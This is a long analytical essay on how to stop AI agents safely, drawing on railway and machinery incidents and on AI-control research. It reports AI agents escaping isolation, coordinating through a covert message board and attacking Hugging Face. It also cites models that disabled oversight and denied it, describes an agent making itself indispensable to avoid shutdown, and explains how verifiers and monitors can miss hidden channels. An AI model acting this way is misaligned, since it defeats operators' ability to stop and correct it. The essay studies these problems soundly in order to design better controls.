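The passenger can pull the handle without knowing any of this, so the design meets the objection about choosing under pressure. But passengers may also not know what pulling the handle has done, as happened at Holland Park station on 25 August 2013.

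*Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how smoke, almost certainly from a faulty motor, entered a crowded train. A passenger pulled the alarm as the train was leaving. The brake stopped it after about five metres, with part of the first carriage in the tunnel.

Those five metres changed what the driver had to do next. If the whole train had been at the platform, the rules would have required the driver to open the doors before investigating. Because part of it was in the tunnel, the driver had to investigate first, and the doors stayed locked so that nobody would step out beside the tunnel wall and touch a live rail.

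The driver asked passengers over the intercom what was wrong. They shouted that there was a fire, but the driver heard "fight". On the platform camera, the driver saw someone pulling hard at the doors and thought they were trying to join the fight. Passengers set off seven alarms in almost three minutes. The driver's training had covered alarms from only one carriage at a time, and the driver thought the first alarm was repeating.

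The driver made no announcement to the whole train, then walked back without a radio to investigate. The line controllers could see on camera that passengers were climbing out, but they couldn't reach the driver to say so.

About 100 seconds after the train stopped, passengers began climbing over the barriers between carriages to reach the platform. Around 13 people, including children, got out this way. A manager opened the first set of doors after about three minutes, and the driver opened the others just under a minute later. The train was not on fire and nobody reported an injury, but anyone who slipped could have fallen onto the track.

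The alarm had stopped the train as designed. RAIB found that fear spread because passengers saw little or no response to the alarms, could not open the doors and saw no staff on the platform. From inside the train, they could not tell whether a rule was keeping the doors shut for their safety or the driver was doing nothing.

RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) describes the same thing happening on a larger scale ten years later. This train stopped with two of its six carriages in the tunnel, again with smoke on board. About 100 of its estimated 500 passengers got out by themselves, some through broken windows. A member of staff on the platform could have opened the doors with a valve on the outside of the train, but radioed for permission first. The instruction to open them came more than two minutes later.

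The lessons of Holland Park had not lasted. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* records that London Underground reviewed the alarm's design, as the investigators had recommended, and proposed no further action. By October 2015 the rail regulator considered all six recommendations from the incident implemented (Eyles, 2015). London Underground used the incident to train staff for some years but then dropped it from the syllabus, Railway Gazette reports. When a stop depends on the system's condition, staff will sometimes face a situation they have rarely met, and they need to remember what to do.

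Under BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail*, a passenger alarm alerts the driver, who decides whether to keep the train moving or stop it somewhere safe. But the train stops automatically if it is at a platform or if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm.

The automatic stop would be useful to copy for agents. In the refund example, anyone on the shop's staff could raise an alarm, and the engineer on call would have one minute to choose a grade. If the engineer did not respond, the system would cut off the agent's access. A hijacked agent could then pay out at most €100 before the cutoff, even if the engineer was asleep.

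### What each answer means for users, operators and bystanders

The three answers place different demands on the person using an agent, the company operating it and anyone else it might harm. The entries below are inferences from the machine and railway cases.

| Who or what chooses the grade | The agent's user | Its operator | A bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person stopping it | Can pause or redirect the work instead of losing it | Has to keep trained people available | May hesitate or choose badly |
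| The designer, in advance | Knows what the button will do, but may lose more work than necessary | Has to weigh the effects beforehand and accept some needless stops | Only has to notice the danger and reach the button |
| The system's condition | Gets a stop that suits the moment, but may not know which one | Has to keep the sensors reliable, report what is happening and train staff for rare cases | May think the stop has failed and try something more dangerous |

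An operator can let some people choose the grade of stop but not others. Users who want to change an agent's instructions halfway through a task have time to choose, and the work at risk is mostly their own. Bystanders have neither the time nor the training to choose, so they need a single button whose effect someone else has already decided.

An operator has to expect more misuse as more people become able to stop its agent. The British train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Strangers could also forge requests to stop an agent. An operator might therefore limit outsiders to pausing the agent until a member of staff has reviewed their request, because a needless pause usually does little harm.

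That compromise fails when the agent has already started something dangerous. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child, who has no account and doesn't understand the system. Even if the child could pause the agent, the oven might stay at its last setting and keep heating. The child needs a physical button on the oven that turns off the heat.

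## The case that machinery is the wrong model

In Perez's example, a button on the oven would turn off the heat, but the agent would keep running and might go on unlocking doors or placing orders through the same household account. He expects many attempts to stop an agent to be similarly partial. He thinks the terms "stop button" and "kill switch" mislead lawmakers because they suggest one machine with one switch. An agent works through several companies' computers at once, no single company can stop all of it, and it may act against attempts to stop it.

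### Where machinery sits among four kinds of stop

Perez asks four questions about any stop: what people can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. He uses the answers to distinguish four "paradigms of interruption".

Agentic AI is the fourth stopping paradigm, after simple stops, sequenced shutdowns and networked stops. In a simple stop, such as an escalator button, the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping rarely makes things worse. In a sequenced shutdown, such as that of a process plant, an abrupt halt can cause an accident, so trained operators follow a set order. In a networked stop, such as a railway's, halting one train changes what the trains around it can safely do, so several people have to coordinate.

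Machinery falls under the first two, the simple stop and the sequenced stop. Perez cites ISO 13850 and the stop categories in describing the simple stop, and returns to the difference between an immediate cut and a controlled stop in describing the sequenced one. This fits the standards, under which the person at the button takes one simple action and the control system handles any sequence.

The paradigms are not strictly ranked by difficulty, since stopping a railway isn't necessarily harder than shutting down a plant. But stopping an agent can involve all of their difficulties at once. The stop might have to follow a safe sequence, come from someone with the authority to order it, and take effect at several companies, while the agent looks for a way around it.

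Usually only someone standing nearby can press a machine's stop button, so the question of who is entitled to press it rarely comes up. An agent, however, may receive its stop command as a message from anywhere. Perez describes one agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants something other than the agent to check who sent a stop command and whether they were entitled to send it.

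### Six places to interrupt an agent

Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt a running agent, and says there may be more.

| Where to interrupt | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The company deploying the agent | The agent's program, which may try another tool |
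| The server running the program | The deploying company or a cloud operator | The same work, if the program starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program and the tool calls it has already made |
| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Work on chips already acquired, which export controls do not reach |
| The electricity supply | A utility or data centre | Effects on other systems |

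Cutting the power may also destroy the logs that investigators would need. Interrupting an agent at any of the six places does not recall a message it has already sent or reverse a payment it has already made.

The law unevenly covers the points where an AI system could be stopped. Perez's survey of forty instruments includes seven with binding stopping requirements. Only three of those apply to an AI system while it is running: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and an older Korean law on information technology. The other four mostly require stopping a service or one customer's use of it. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels identifying AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else. None of the forty instruments covers the server, processors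 or electricity supply that the system runs on.

The EU AI Act divides the power to halt a system among the person overseeing it, the company using it, its provider and the market regulator. It sets the order in which they must inform one another but not in which they must act, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The provider's duties can pass to a company that puts its own name on the system, even if another company still runs the model and is better able to stop it.

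The survey leaves out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. It also doesn't cover the EU Machinery Regulation, so the law may still require an emergency stop on a robot controlled by an agent.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately classified the other 1,400, using the database's summary and up to eight reports for each incident. Where the models disagreed, Perez applied rules he had fixed in advance or decided the case himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

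Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80%. In the other 241, the most common stop was a company's decision to withdraw or suspend its own system.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private company's decision | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off within the system | 32 |

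The 80% includes harms that were over before anyone intervened, such as a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer and killed its driver, so it doesn't measure how often stop buttons fail. A catalogue of harms also omits many stops that worked, since fewer people report a harm that never happened. Most of the incidents involve problems like deepfakes, defamation and biased classification, which have little to do with halting an agent.

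Only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems, which for Perez include self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Something stopped the system in 32% of these incidents, compared with 18% of those involving non-agentic systems. Of the 82 agentic incidents without a stop, 30 happened where the technology to stop the system was missing and 5 where the legal authority was missing. His figures imply that in the remaining 47 somebody could have stopped the system but didn't.

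Of the 30 cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. Most of the missing stops were therefore on machines, which counts somewhat against the view that machinery is the wrong model. In the two cases that Perez describes, the Tesla and a security robot that ran into a small child, the machine lacked a way to detect the hazard in time, so a better method of cutting the power would not have helped.

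Perez is cautious about these results, especially those on autonomy, which rest on his least reliable classifications. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. He rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed 5. He settled the remaining doubtful cases against his own argument. Settling them the other way would raise the share with no stop to about 86%.

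### Stopping the Hugging Face intrusion from outside

The intrusion at Hugging Face, two months after the database snapshot of May 2026, is much closer to what Perez has in mind. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to communicate through a store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes how the agents used this unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days. The investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the program scoring their test worked.

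OpenAI could have stopped one of these agents, but the others would have kept running and would still have had everything it had told them. Perez treats the message board as another place where someone could have interrupted the agents, one that none of the laws he surveyed covers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's side. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software and let the intruder run its own code there. Over a weekend the intruder collected credentials and moved into several groups of internal computers. It worked from many short-lived sandboxes and kept moving its control system between public services, so Hugging Face had no single process to kill.

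Hugging Face instead closed the two weaknesses, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These measures did not depend on the agents' cooperation, and the company did not know which model the agents ran on. When it tried to analyse the intruder's log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers, and it advises other companies to have one ready before an attack.

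This halt worked much like an immediate cut, but only on Hugging Face's systems. Replacing those credentials could not have prevented the agents from attacking another company. Only someone who controlled the agents' programs or models could have prevented that, and OpenAI had not yet traced the intrusion to its test.

### Coordinated shutdown

Lu and Perez both start from the problem that work can continue after an agent stops, but Lu looks for an engineering solution, called coordinated shutdown. It relies on the shutdown controller described earlier, which uses a record of everything the agent has started.

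The halt must also reach any agents that help run the test. Other agents may have read the first agent's saved instructions and started their own work, which the controller may have to stop too. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops.

A separate verifier then checks the result. It can do this even if the agent is far more capable, because checking whether a program is still running is much easier than working out what the program was for. But the verifier confirms only the conditions it was told to check. If nobody told it to look for a message board, it could report a complete shutdown while the instructions on the board remained.

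The controller also depends on complete records. Without them, it may be unable to tell which tasks belong to the agent, and may have to interrupt unrelated work to be safe. A record of the tasks that OpenAI's agents officially delegated would have missed whatever they arranged on the board.

Lu designed this method for a test environment that one team controls, where it does much to solve the problem of work that continues elsewhere. It helps much less with divided control, because a company's shutdown controller cannot cancel a task on someone else's server unless the server's owner has agreed to let it.

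### Large machines have many parts too

We can infer from the machinery standards, in reply to Perez, that distribution alone does not make an agent unlike a machine. A factory line may have dozens of drives, and its designer gives each emergency stop a span of control, the section of the line that it halts. Railways coordinated stops over much longer distances. By 1898, the guard of a stalled London train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying explosive caps on the rail to warn the next driver.

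Having many parts can make an agent easier to stop. An agent can make a payment only if the model requests it, the program sends it and the bank accepts it, so blocking any one of these steps prevents new payments. If each block worked 90% of the time and failed independently of the others, all three would fail together once in 1,000 attempts (0.1³).

Suppose the agent has started three separate programs, each of which can pay through a different bank without calling the model again. Someone has to block all three to stop the payments. If each block independently works 90% of the time, all three will work only 73% of the time (0.9³). The number of companies therefore matters less than how many separate routes lead to the harm and whether those routes share a step that someone can block.

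A factory designer knows where all the drives are, and they stay in place. An agent can start programs, choose new tools and hand work to other agents, so a span of control may be out of date within hours of being drawn up. An operator can reduce this problem by letting the agent delegate only through a channel that records every task. This makes the agent more like a machine with a known set of parts, as long as it cannot find another channel.

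Divided ownership is harder to deal with. One company usually runs a factory line and can put stop buttons wherever they are needed, but nobody owns everything an agent uses. Perez points to the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. They were volunteers, and one participant recalled that the group couldn't force members to do anything because they would quit.

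Perez would therefore require a plan, drawn up before an agent is deployed, that binds every company whose help would be needed to stop it. A public agency could also order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt an agent in an emergency. The plan resembles the work of a designer who links several machines and decides beforehand which ones stop together. Perez also wants what is in effect an emergency stop, a button like the one on the oven, wherever an agent controls physical equipment. He makes a strong argument against relying on one switch for a whole agent, but much of the machinery standards' approach still holds.

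### Whether resistance breaks the comparison

Perez argues that agents differ from every earlier technology because they can act strategically against a stop. A train resists only through its momentum. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, but people had programmed them to. A capable agent could work out on its own how its stop mechanism works and try to defeat it.

Under machinery standards, a motor that keeps driving when it should brake has its power removed. An independent cutoff can likewise halt an agent that ignores an order to stop. Resistance therefore rules out stops that rely only on the agent to carry them out, but not a controlled stop backed by an independent cutoff.

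Estimates of reliability are harder to carry over. An engineer can measure how often a relay fails and add a second one, because the two will seldom fail together by chance. But an agent, unlike a faulty motor, might search for the weaker relay. A kill switch that had worked in 1,000 drills could fail the first time an agent had a reason to disable it, and the three blocks on the payment could all fail at once. People have also deliberately attacked industrial safety systems. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

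An agent could also prevent a stop by hiding the reason for one. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and then denied it. Machines do not hide their behavior from supervisors. Even a stop that works perfectly is useless if nobody knows it is needed. This problem weakens the comparison more than distribution does, because no choice of stop category can solve it. The operator needs records that the agent cannot alter and people or programs that check them.

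Resistance seems to have been rare so far. Perez found only two examples in his 1,213 incidents. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. He doesn't describe either system disabling its own off switch. But half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, so the count is a poor guide to what current agents will do.

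The more recent Hugging Face intrusion is evidence both for and against external controls. OpenAI's agents escaped the controls that OpenAI had placed around them, but Hugging Face then stopped them with its own. A control must therefore be both outside the agent and impossible for the agent to change, unlike the supposedly read-only store, which the agent was able to change.

### Conditions for restarting an agent

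Resetting a machine's emergency stop and restarting the machine are separate steps, which leaves time to check that nobody is in danger. An agent needs a further check, because whatever went wrong may still be in its saved state. If a hijacker's instruction is in the agent's memory, the agent may read and obey it again as soon as it restarts. Lu therefore adds a review of any saved state that the agent will reuse, in addition to the checked configuration. People decide whether to resume, using the verifier's findings.

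Perez also asks who may authorise a restart and what they must prove, which none of the forty instruments specifies. He takes aviation as a model. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, without setting a date for its return. It lifted the order in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections that each aircraft needed "before further flight". The return required removing the danger but not completing the accident investigation.

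AI companies have followed similar sequences without a law prescribing them. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models after a US government order that cited a way around their safeguards. It restored access in stages after training a filter that blocked the method. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. It then kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

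Resuming on a small scale limits the damage if resuming turns out to be unsafe. An operator could do the same with a single agent, for example by letting it read customer records for a day before restoring its credential to delete them. But a company that sets its own conditions can relax them when a restart becomes urgent. Perez proposes that a government stop order state the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them.

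## Which kind of stop leaves things safe

An operator has time to check an agent before restarting it but may not have time before stopping it, and the stop itself can do harm. Supporters of an immediate cut expect little damage from a system that has lost its power or access, while supporters of a controlled stop expect more damage from work that breaks off halfway. Physical systems are useful for comparing these expectations because investigators can see afterwards what fell, rolled or burned.

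### Robots that need power to stand

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is usually safe once its brakes are on and its power is off. A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so braking them and cutting the power may make it fall over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, warns that a humanoid with all its joints braked and unpowered is "not necessarily in a safe state". Designers have to assume that it is unstable in whatever pose the brakes lock it in.

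The average current model is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. With locked joints, it would topple roughly like a rigid pole. When a uniform pole of length *L* tips over from its foot, its top hits the ground at √(3*gL*), where *g* is 9.8 m/s². The top of this robot would land at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h, and could badly injure a child or anyone else underneath.

Prather and Keller rank what a humanoid robot could do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column of the table below is an inference from their descriptions.

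| Level | What the robot does | What has to work after the stop or fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to every component at once | Nothing |
| 1 | Applies brakes that absorb its energy | The brakes |
| 2 | Curls up to cover its dangerous parts, whatever is around it | Power and joint control |
| 3 | Looks at its surroundings, then moves to a safe position | Power, joint control and perception |
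| 4 | Always moves so that a collapse would miss people | Nothing |

A variant of level 3 keeps enough power in the joints to finish the movement even if the main supply fails. Level 4 relies entirely on precautions taken before the failure. For example, a robot working beside someone might lean slightly so that it would fall away from them.

At the higher levels, a humanoid that recoils or swings an arm to keep its balance may hit a bystander, and safety standards usually forbid a stop that adds new hazards. The reliability of such a response is also hard to measure. Engineers rate ordinary safety functions by dangerous failures per hour, which works for a part such as a relay. But whether a robot regains its balance depends on its pose, the floor and how hard someone bumped it, so it can fall even when every part is working.

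ISO is drafting a safety standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee has begun consulting its members on the text. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in someone's home. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028.

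### Losing contact with Spot and Digit

Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, has both kinds of stop. *E-Stop Service*, the company's guide for programmers, calls them CUT and SETTLE_THEN_CUT. CUT removes power from the actuators immediately, as in category 0. With SETTLE_THEN_CUT, the robot tries to stop and sit down before the power goes off, as in category 1. According to the company's *Robot Services*, an abrupt loss of motor power makes the robot drop, so the company encourages programmers to use the gentler stop where possible.

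Spot can also stop without an order. One or more remote computers check in at intervals, and each check-in must answer a new challenge from the robot, which helps to show that a live program is at the other end. A wrong answer does not reset the check-in timer. If a computer misses its deadline, or checks in but signals that the robot may not operate, the robot turns off motor power. Changing the list of computers while the motors are running also cuts power abruptly, so even a routine settings change can make the robot fall.

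The protection depends on the deadline. For the one computer whose check-ins the robot's firmware verifies, the deadline can be as long as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. Since software version 3.3, Spot has also been able to run without this service.

Railways have long treated a missing signal as a reason to stop. Perez describes the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, under which a driver who ran over a warning detonator and then saw no other signal had to treat that as a danger signal. A train that has stopped on level track stays where it is, but a legged robot also needs a safe way to get to the ground, and it may still have control of its legs after losing contact with a distant computer.

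Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added an external safety controller to the remote emergency stop on Digit, its two-legged robot for warehouses and factories. When communication with that controller failed, Digit fell, "creating new risks not previously accounted for".

Agility then gave Digit an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop, so that the robot could come to rest under control if it lost communication. The company showed both at a trade fair in March 2025, along with an emergency stop button on the robot, according to The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025). Agility did not consider these features enough to protect people nearby, and every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. The company wants its next model to work without barriers by keeping a safe distance from people.

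### Shutting down a plant in order

A humanoid's problem is its own weight. A chemical plant's is the heat and pressure that make a set order of shutdown necessary.

Suppose a chemical reaction in a reactor gives off heat. Cutting the electricity to the whole building would help by stopping the pump that brings in fresh chemicals, but it would also stop the pump that cools the reactor. It would be safer to close the feed, keep cooling the reactor until the reaction died down, and only then turn off the cooling pump.

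Perez describes several layers of protection behind such a sequence. Operators first respond to an alarm. If a measurement such as pressure still crosses its limit, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a safe state its designers defined in advance. Relief valves and physical containment come after that. In the United States, a court that halts a workplace because of an imminent danger must still let the employer stop work "in a safe and orderly manner".

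Process plants also provide evidence for cutting power immediately. In a common design, losing power or a control signal moves the plant towards its safe state. For example, a spring can close the feed valve as soon as the electricity holding it open fails. In the imagined reactor, a stop should cut power to that valve but not to the cooling pump. Choosing a kind of stop for the whole plant therefore requires knowing what each part does without power.

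### The parked train at Lac-Mégantic

On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked an oil train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles uphill from Lac-Mégantic. The official account is the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014). The train weighed about 10,290 tons and the slope averaged 0.92%, so gravity pulled it downhill with about 0.92% of its weight, or roughly 95 tons.

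Two sets of brakes resisted that pull. The engineer had set the hand brakes, which need no power, on seven vehicles. The locomotives' air brakes were also on, but they would weaken as air leaked out unless a running engine replaced it. The engineer shut down four of the five locomotives and left the front one running, though it was smoking.

That locomotive caught fire. Firefighters used the emergency fuel cut-off to stop the engine and put out the fire, then switched off the electrical breakers, in keeping with the railway's instructions. The firefighters and a railway foreman reported the train's condition to the traffic controller and left.

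With no engine running, the air slowly leaked away. The train began to roll at about 1 a.m., reached 65 mph and derailed near the centre of the town. About 6 million litres of crude oil spilled, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters had a good reason to stop the engine, since leaving it running would have fed the fire. But stopping it also removed part of what was holding the train. The investigators found that the seven hand brakes could not hold the train without the locomotives' air brakes, according to Elizabeth May's *Backgrounder*, which reprints their findings. Stopping the engine and setting enough hand brakes while there was still air in the system would have dealt with both dangers.

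The engineer had tested the hand brakes without releasing the locomotives' air brakes. Both sets of brakes were holding the train during the test, so it could not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold it.

Standing still was not good evidence of safety either. The train was motionless when everyone left it. After the derailment, the locomotives broke away and stopped in two sections on an uphill slope beyond the town centre. About an hour and a half later, one section rolled back into the other, and both moved another 106 feet towards the town. Railway officials then tightened the hand brakes again.

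### The robotaxi that should have stayed where it was

The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster is strong evidence against cutting power without preparation, but an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is equally strong evidence against assuming that an orderly manoeuvre is safe.

A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which hit her too. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response. In a statement releasing the firm's report, Cruise acknowledged that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging the woman with it.

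Carrier Management (2024) reports the technical findings of the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car could not have predicted the first collision, and it slowed only slightly before it hit the woman. As she fell, most of her body except her legs dropped out of view of the lidar, a laser sensor that detects objects. The car's left wheel ran over her, and the car stopped.

It could then have made an emergency stop in place. Instead it moved off again at 7.7 mph and headed for the kerb, because its software was designed to get it out of the way after a minor collision.

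Pulling over was a controlled stop, but the car did not need one, because it had already halted and could have stayed there without further driving. Its motor, steering and brakes all worked. The manoeuvre did harm because the software was wrong about what had happened. Cutting power immediately when the car first halted would have prevented it from dragging the woman.

The safeguards that usually make a controlled stop acceptable would probably not have helped. At a steady 7.7 mph, a car covers 20 feet in about 1.8 seconds, so a time limit would have had to be much shorter than that. A company might accept the €200 of damage that a faulty agent could do in a second in the record-moving example, but here even the first second was intolerable. A monitor would have had to check for a person under the car. One that checked only the car's speed and path might have found nothing wrong, because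 the car was moving as its software directed.

Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, which ran the investigation, represents both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. That omission matters more for judging the companies than for judging the car's movements. The finding about the dragging is also unfavourable to the client that paid for the report, which makes it easier to believe. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting the woman, leaving out what it did next.

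The accident shows that a controlled stop is not always the cautious option, even when the machinery works. One accident cannot show how often pulling over is the wrong choice, and a car that always stopped immediately after a collision might leave its passengers in fast traffic.

### What decides each case

The cases differ in how much energy the system had stored, whether it depended on continued power or control, and whether its human or automated controller understood the situation. The comparison, including the last column, is inferred from the accounts above.

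| System | Stored energy | What depended on power or control | Was the situation understood? | Safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing humanoid | Its raised weight | Balance | Usually, if its sensors work | Get down, then cut |
| Chemical reactor | Heat, pressure, an unfinished reaction | Cooling | Yes, if the measurements are right | Follow the set order |
| Train at Nantes | A loaded train on a slope | The air brakes | No, the hand brakes were too weak | Secure the train, then shut down |
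| Cruise car after its first halt | Very little | Very little | No, the software misread the collision | Stay in place |

An immediate cut is dangerous when a system holds stored energy or depends on continued control, while a controlled stop is dangerous when the system has misjudged its situation. The Cruise car is an easy case in hindsight, because an immediate cut would have done almost no harm and the manoeuvre was based on a wrong assessment of the situation.

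In the hardest case, which combines all three, a humanoid is standing over a person its cameras cannot see. If it sits down, it may crush the person, and if it loses power, it may fall on them. Neither kind of stop is good by then, so the designer has to prevent the situation, for instance by keeping people at least the robot's own height away, or add something that works without power or perception, such as an overhead harness.

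### Stored energy and continued control in software

Work that an agent has already scheduled or handed on can take effect after the agent stops. This is the closest thing software has to the energy a machine stores in a raised weight or under pressure. The size of the effects may be hard to see, since one line in a schedule can release a payment of €10 or €10 million.

Some AI agents, like machines that need continued control to stay safe, keep a situation tolerable only by acting repeatedly. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the example of a system in charge of an electricity network, where switching the system off directly may be dangerous.

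A smaller example shows how to measure the dependence. Suppose an agent tops up the account a company uses to pay its suppliers. The account holds €60,000, and €10,000 leaves it every hour. If someone cuts the agent off, payments start to fail after six hours. An immediate cut at 10 a.m. is harmless if the finance staff are at their desks. If the cut comes at 6 p.m. and nobody is due back for 14 hours, the account will run €80,000 short.

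A controlled stop could transfer the missing €80,000 before the agent lost its access. But if an intruder has hijacked the agent, the company should fear a large transfer just before the cut. An overdraft arranged with the bank would be safer because it covers the gap without the agent, just as a brake that closes when the power fails stops a machine without power.

Some harm continues even when the stop works perfectly. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and so shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which would take days to recover. The country would need another water supply in the meantime.

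The need to understand the situation applies directly to software. For example, the agent moving records has to confirm that a copy has arrived before it removes the original.

### The condition that shutdown be harmless

Carey and Everitt make the effect of shutdown part of a formal definition of an agent that people can control. They call such an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

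- **Obedience:** it always shuts down when a person tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that the person orders a shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting it continue would be worse.
- **Caution:** shutting it down does no harm on average.

Let *U* measure how well things turn out for the person, with 0 as neutral, and let *U*₀ be its value if the agent shuts down. Caution requires that E[*U*₀] ≥ 0, meaning that the expected (average) result of shutting down is at least neutral for the person.

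Together, the three conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, the person orders a shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The average result is therefore never worse than the average of *U*₀, which caution keeps from falling below zero.

Without caution, an agent could avoid being switched off by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent runs a power network badly and does the public 60 units of harm, but switching it off would cause a blackout that does 100. The agent would obey an order to stop, but even a vigilant person would have no reason to give one. Caution rules this agent out because shutting it down has a value of −100. A company could become just as dependent on a perfectly honest agent if its staff gradually forgot how to do the work themselves.

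Because the condition uses an average, an agent can pass even if shutting it down occasionally does serious harm. If 99 shutdowns in 100 had a value of 1 and the other had a value of −50, the average would be 0.49, which passes. Carey and Everitt assume that *U* already reflects any dislike of risk, so a person who especially feared the bad outcome might score it at −100. The average would then be −0.01, and the agent would fail. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) restates the condition more strictly, requiring that shutdown is never harmful, so the agent would fail with either score.

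The model covers both an agent that shuts itself down and a person who pulls the plug, so an operator with two kinds of stop should check each for caution. The humanoid robot Digit might pass when it comes to rest under control but fail when its battery dies. If an immediate cut backs up a controlled stop, the cut has to be tolerable too, because it will sometimes come before the agent has finished stopping.

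Caution is harder to verify than to define because it depends on what people value. Designers who could specify those values completely would have much less need for a stop. Carey and Everitt suggest training methods that favour small or reversible effects, which do not require specifying those values completely.

### A test for a safe state

A system is in a safe state if it causes no further harm when left alone. The cases suggest testing for this by removing everything that the stop will remove or that could fail later, leaving the system alone for as long as it might go unattended, and checking for harm everywhere the system could have an effect.

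The hand brake test at Nantes was done with the air brakes still on, so it could not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. Someone testing whether an agent can be stopped safely could make the same mistake by ending its process but leaving its credentials valid, or by running the test while an engineer quietly fixes whatever breaks.

The waiting time matters just as much. The agent that tops up the payment account passes a five-hour test but fails a 14-hour one. Tests on copies of the real systems can shorten the wait somewhat by moving the clock forward, which would also reveal a task scheduled for midnight.

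If a system can be cut off safely at every stage of its work, its operator can stop it immediately and has little reason to risk a controlled stop. If it can be cut off safely only at certain stages, it needs a way to reach one of them, and the operator has to know what information the system relies on to get there. The Cruise car's software was heading for the kerb but had incorrect information about what lay in between.

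An electricity network might never pass a test of whether it is safe to stop, because someone or something has to keep balancing supply and demand. For such a system, Carey and Everitt describe the ideal shutdown as one in which the agent stops influencing the world and responsibly hands control back to its user. A successor therefore has to be ready to take over, and the test has to include the handover.

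## Whether agents use a grace period to stop or to keep working

If people can stop a system safely only at certain stages of its work, the system needs time to reach one of them. Giving an agent that time makes sense only if the agent uses it to wind down. If the agent keeps working on its task, the delay only adds to the harm, as it did on the belt whose motor failed to brake.

Most of the evidence is about whether agents obey an order to stop immediately, which is a slightly different question. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 such tests on seven models.

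### Inserting a stop order into recorded work

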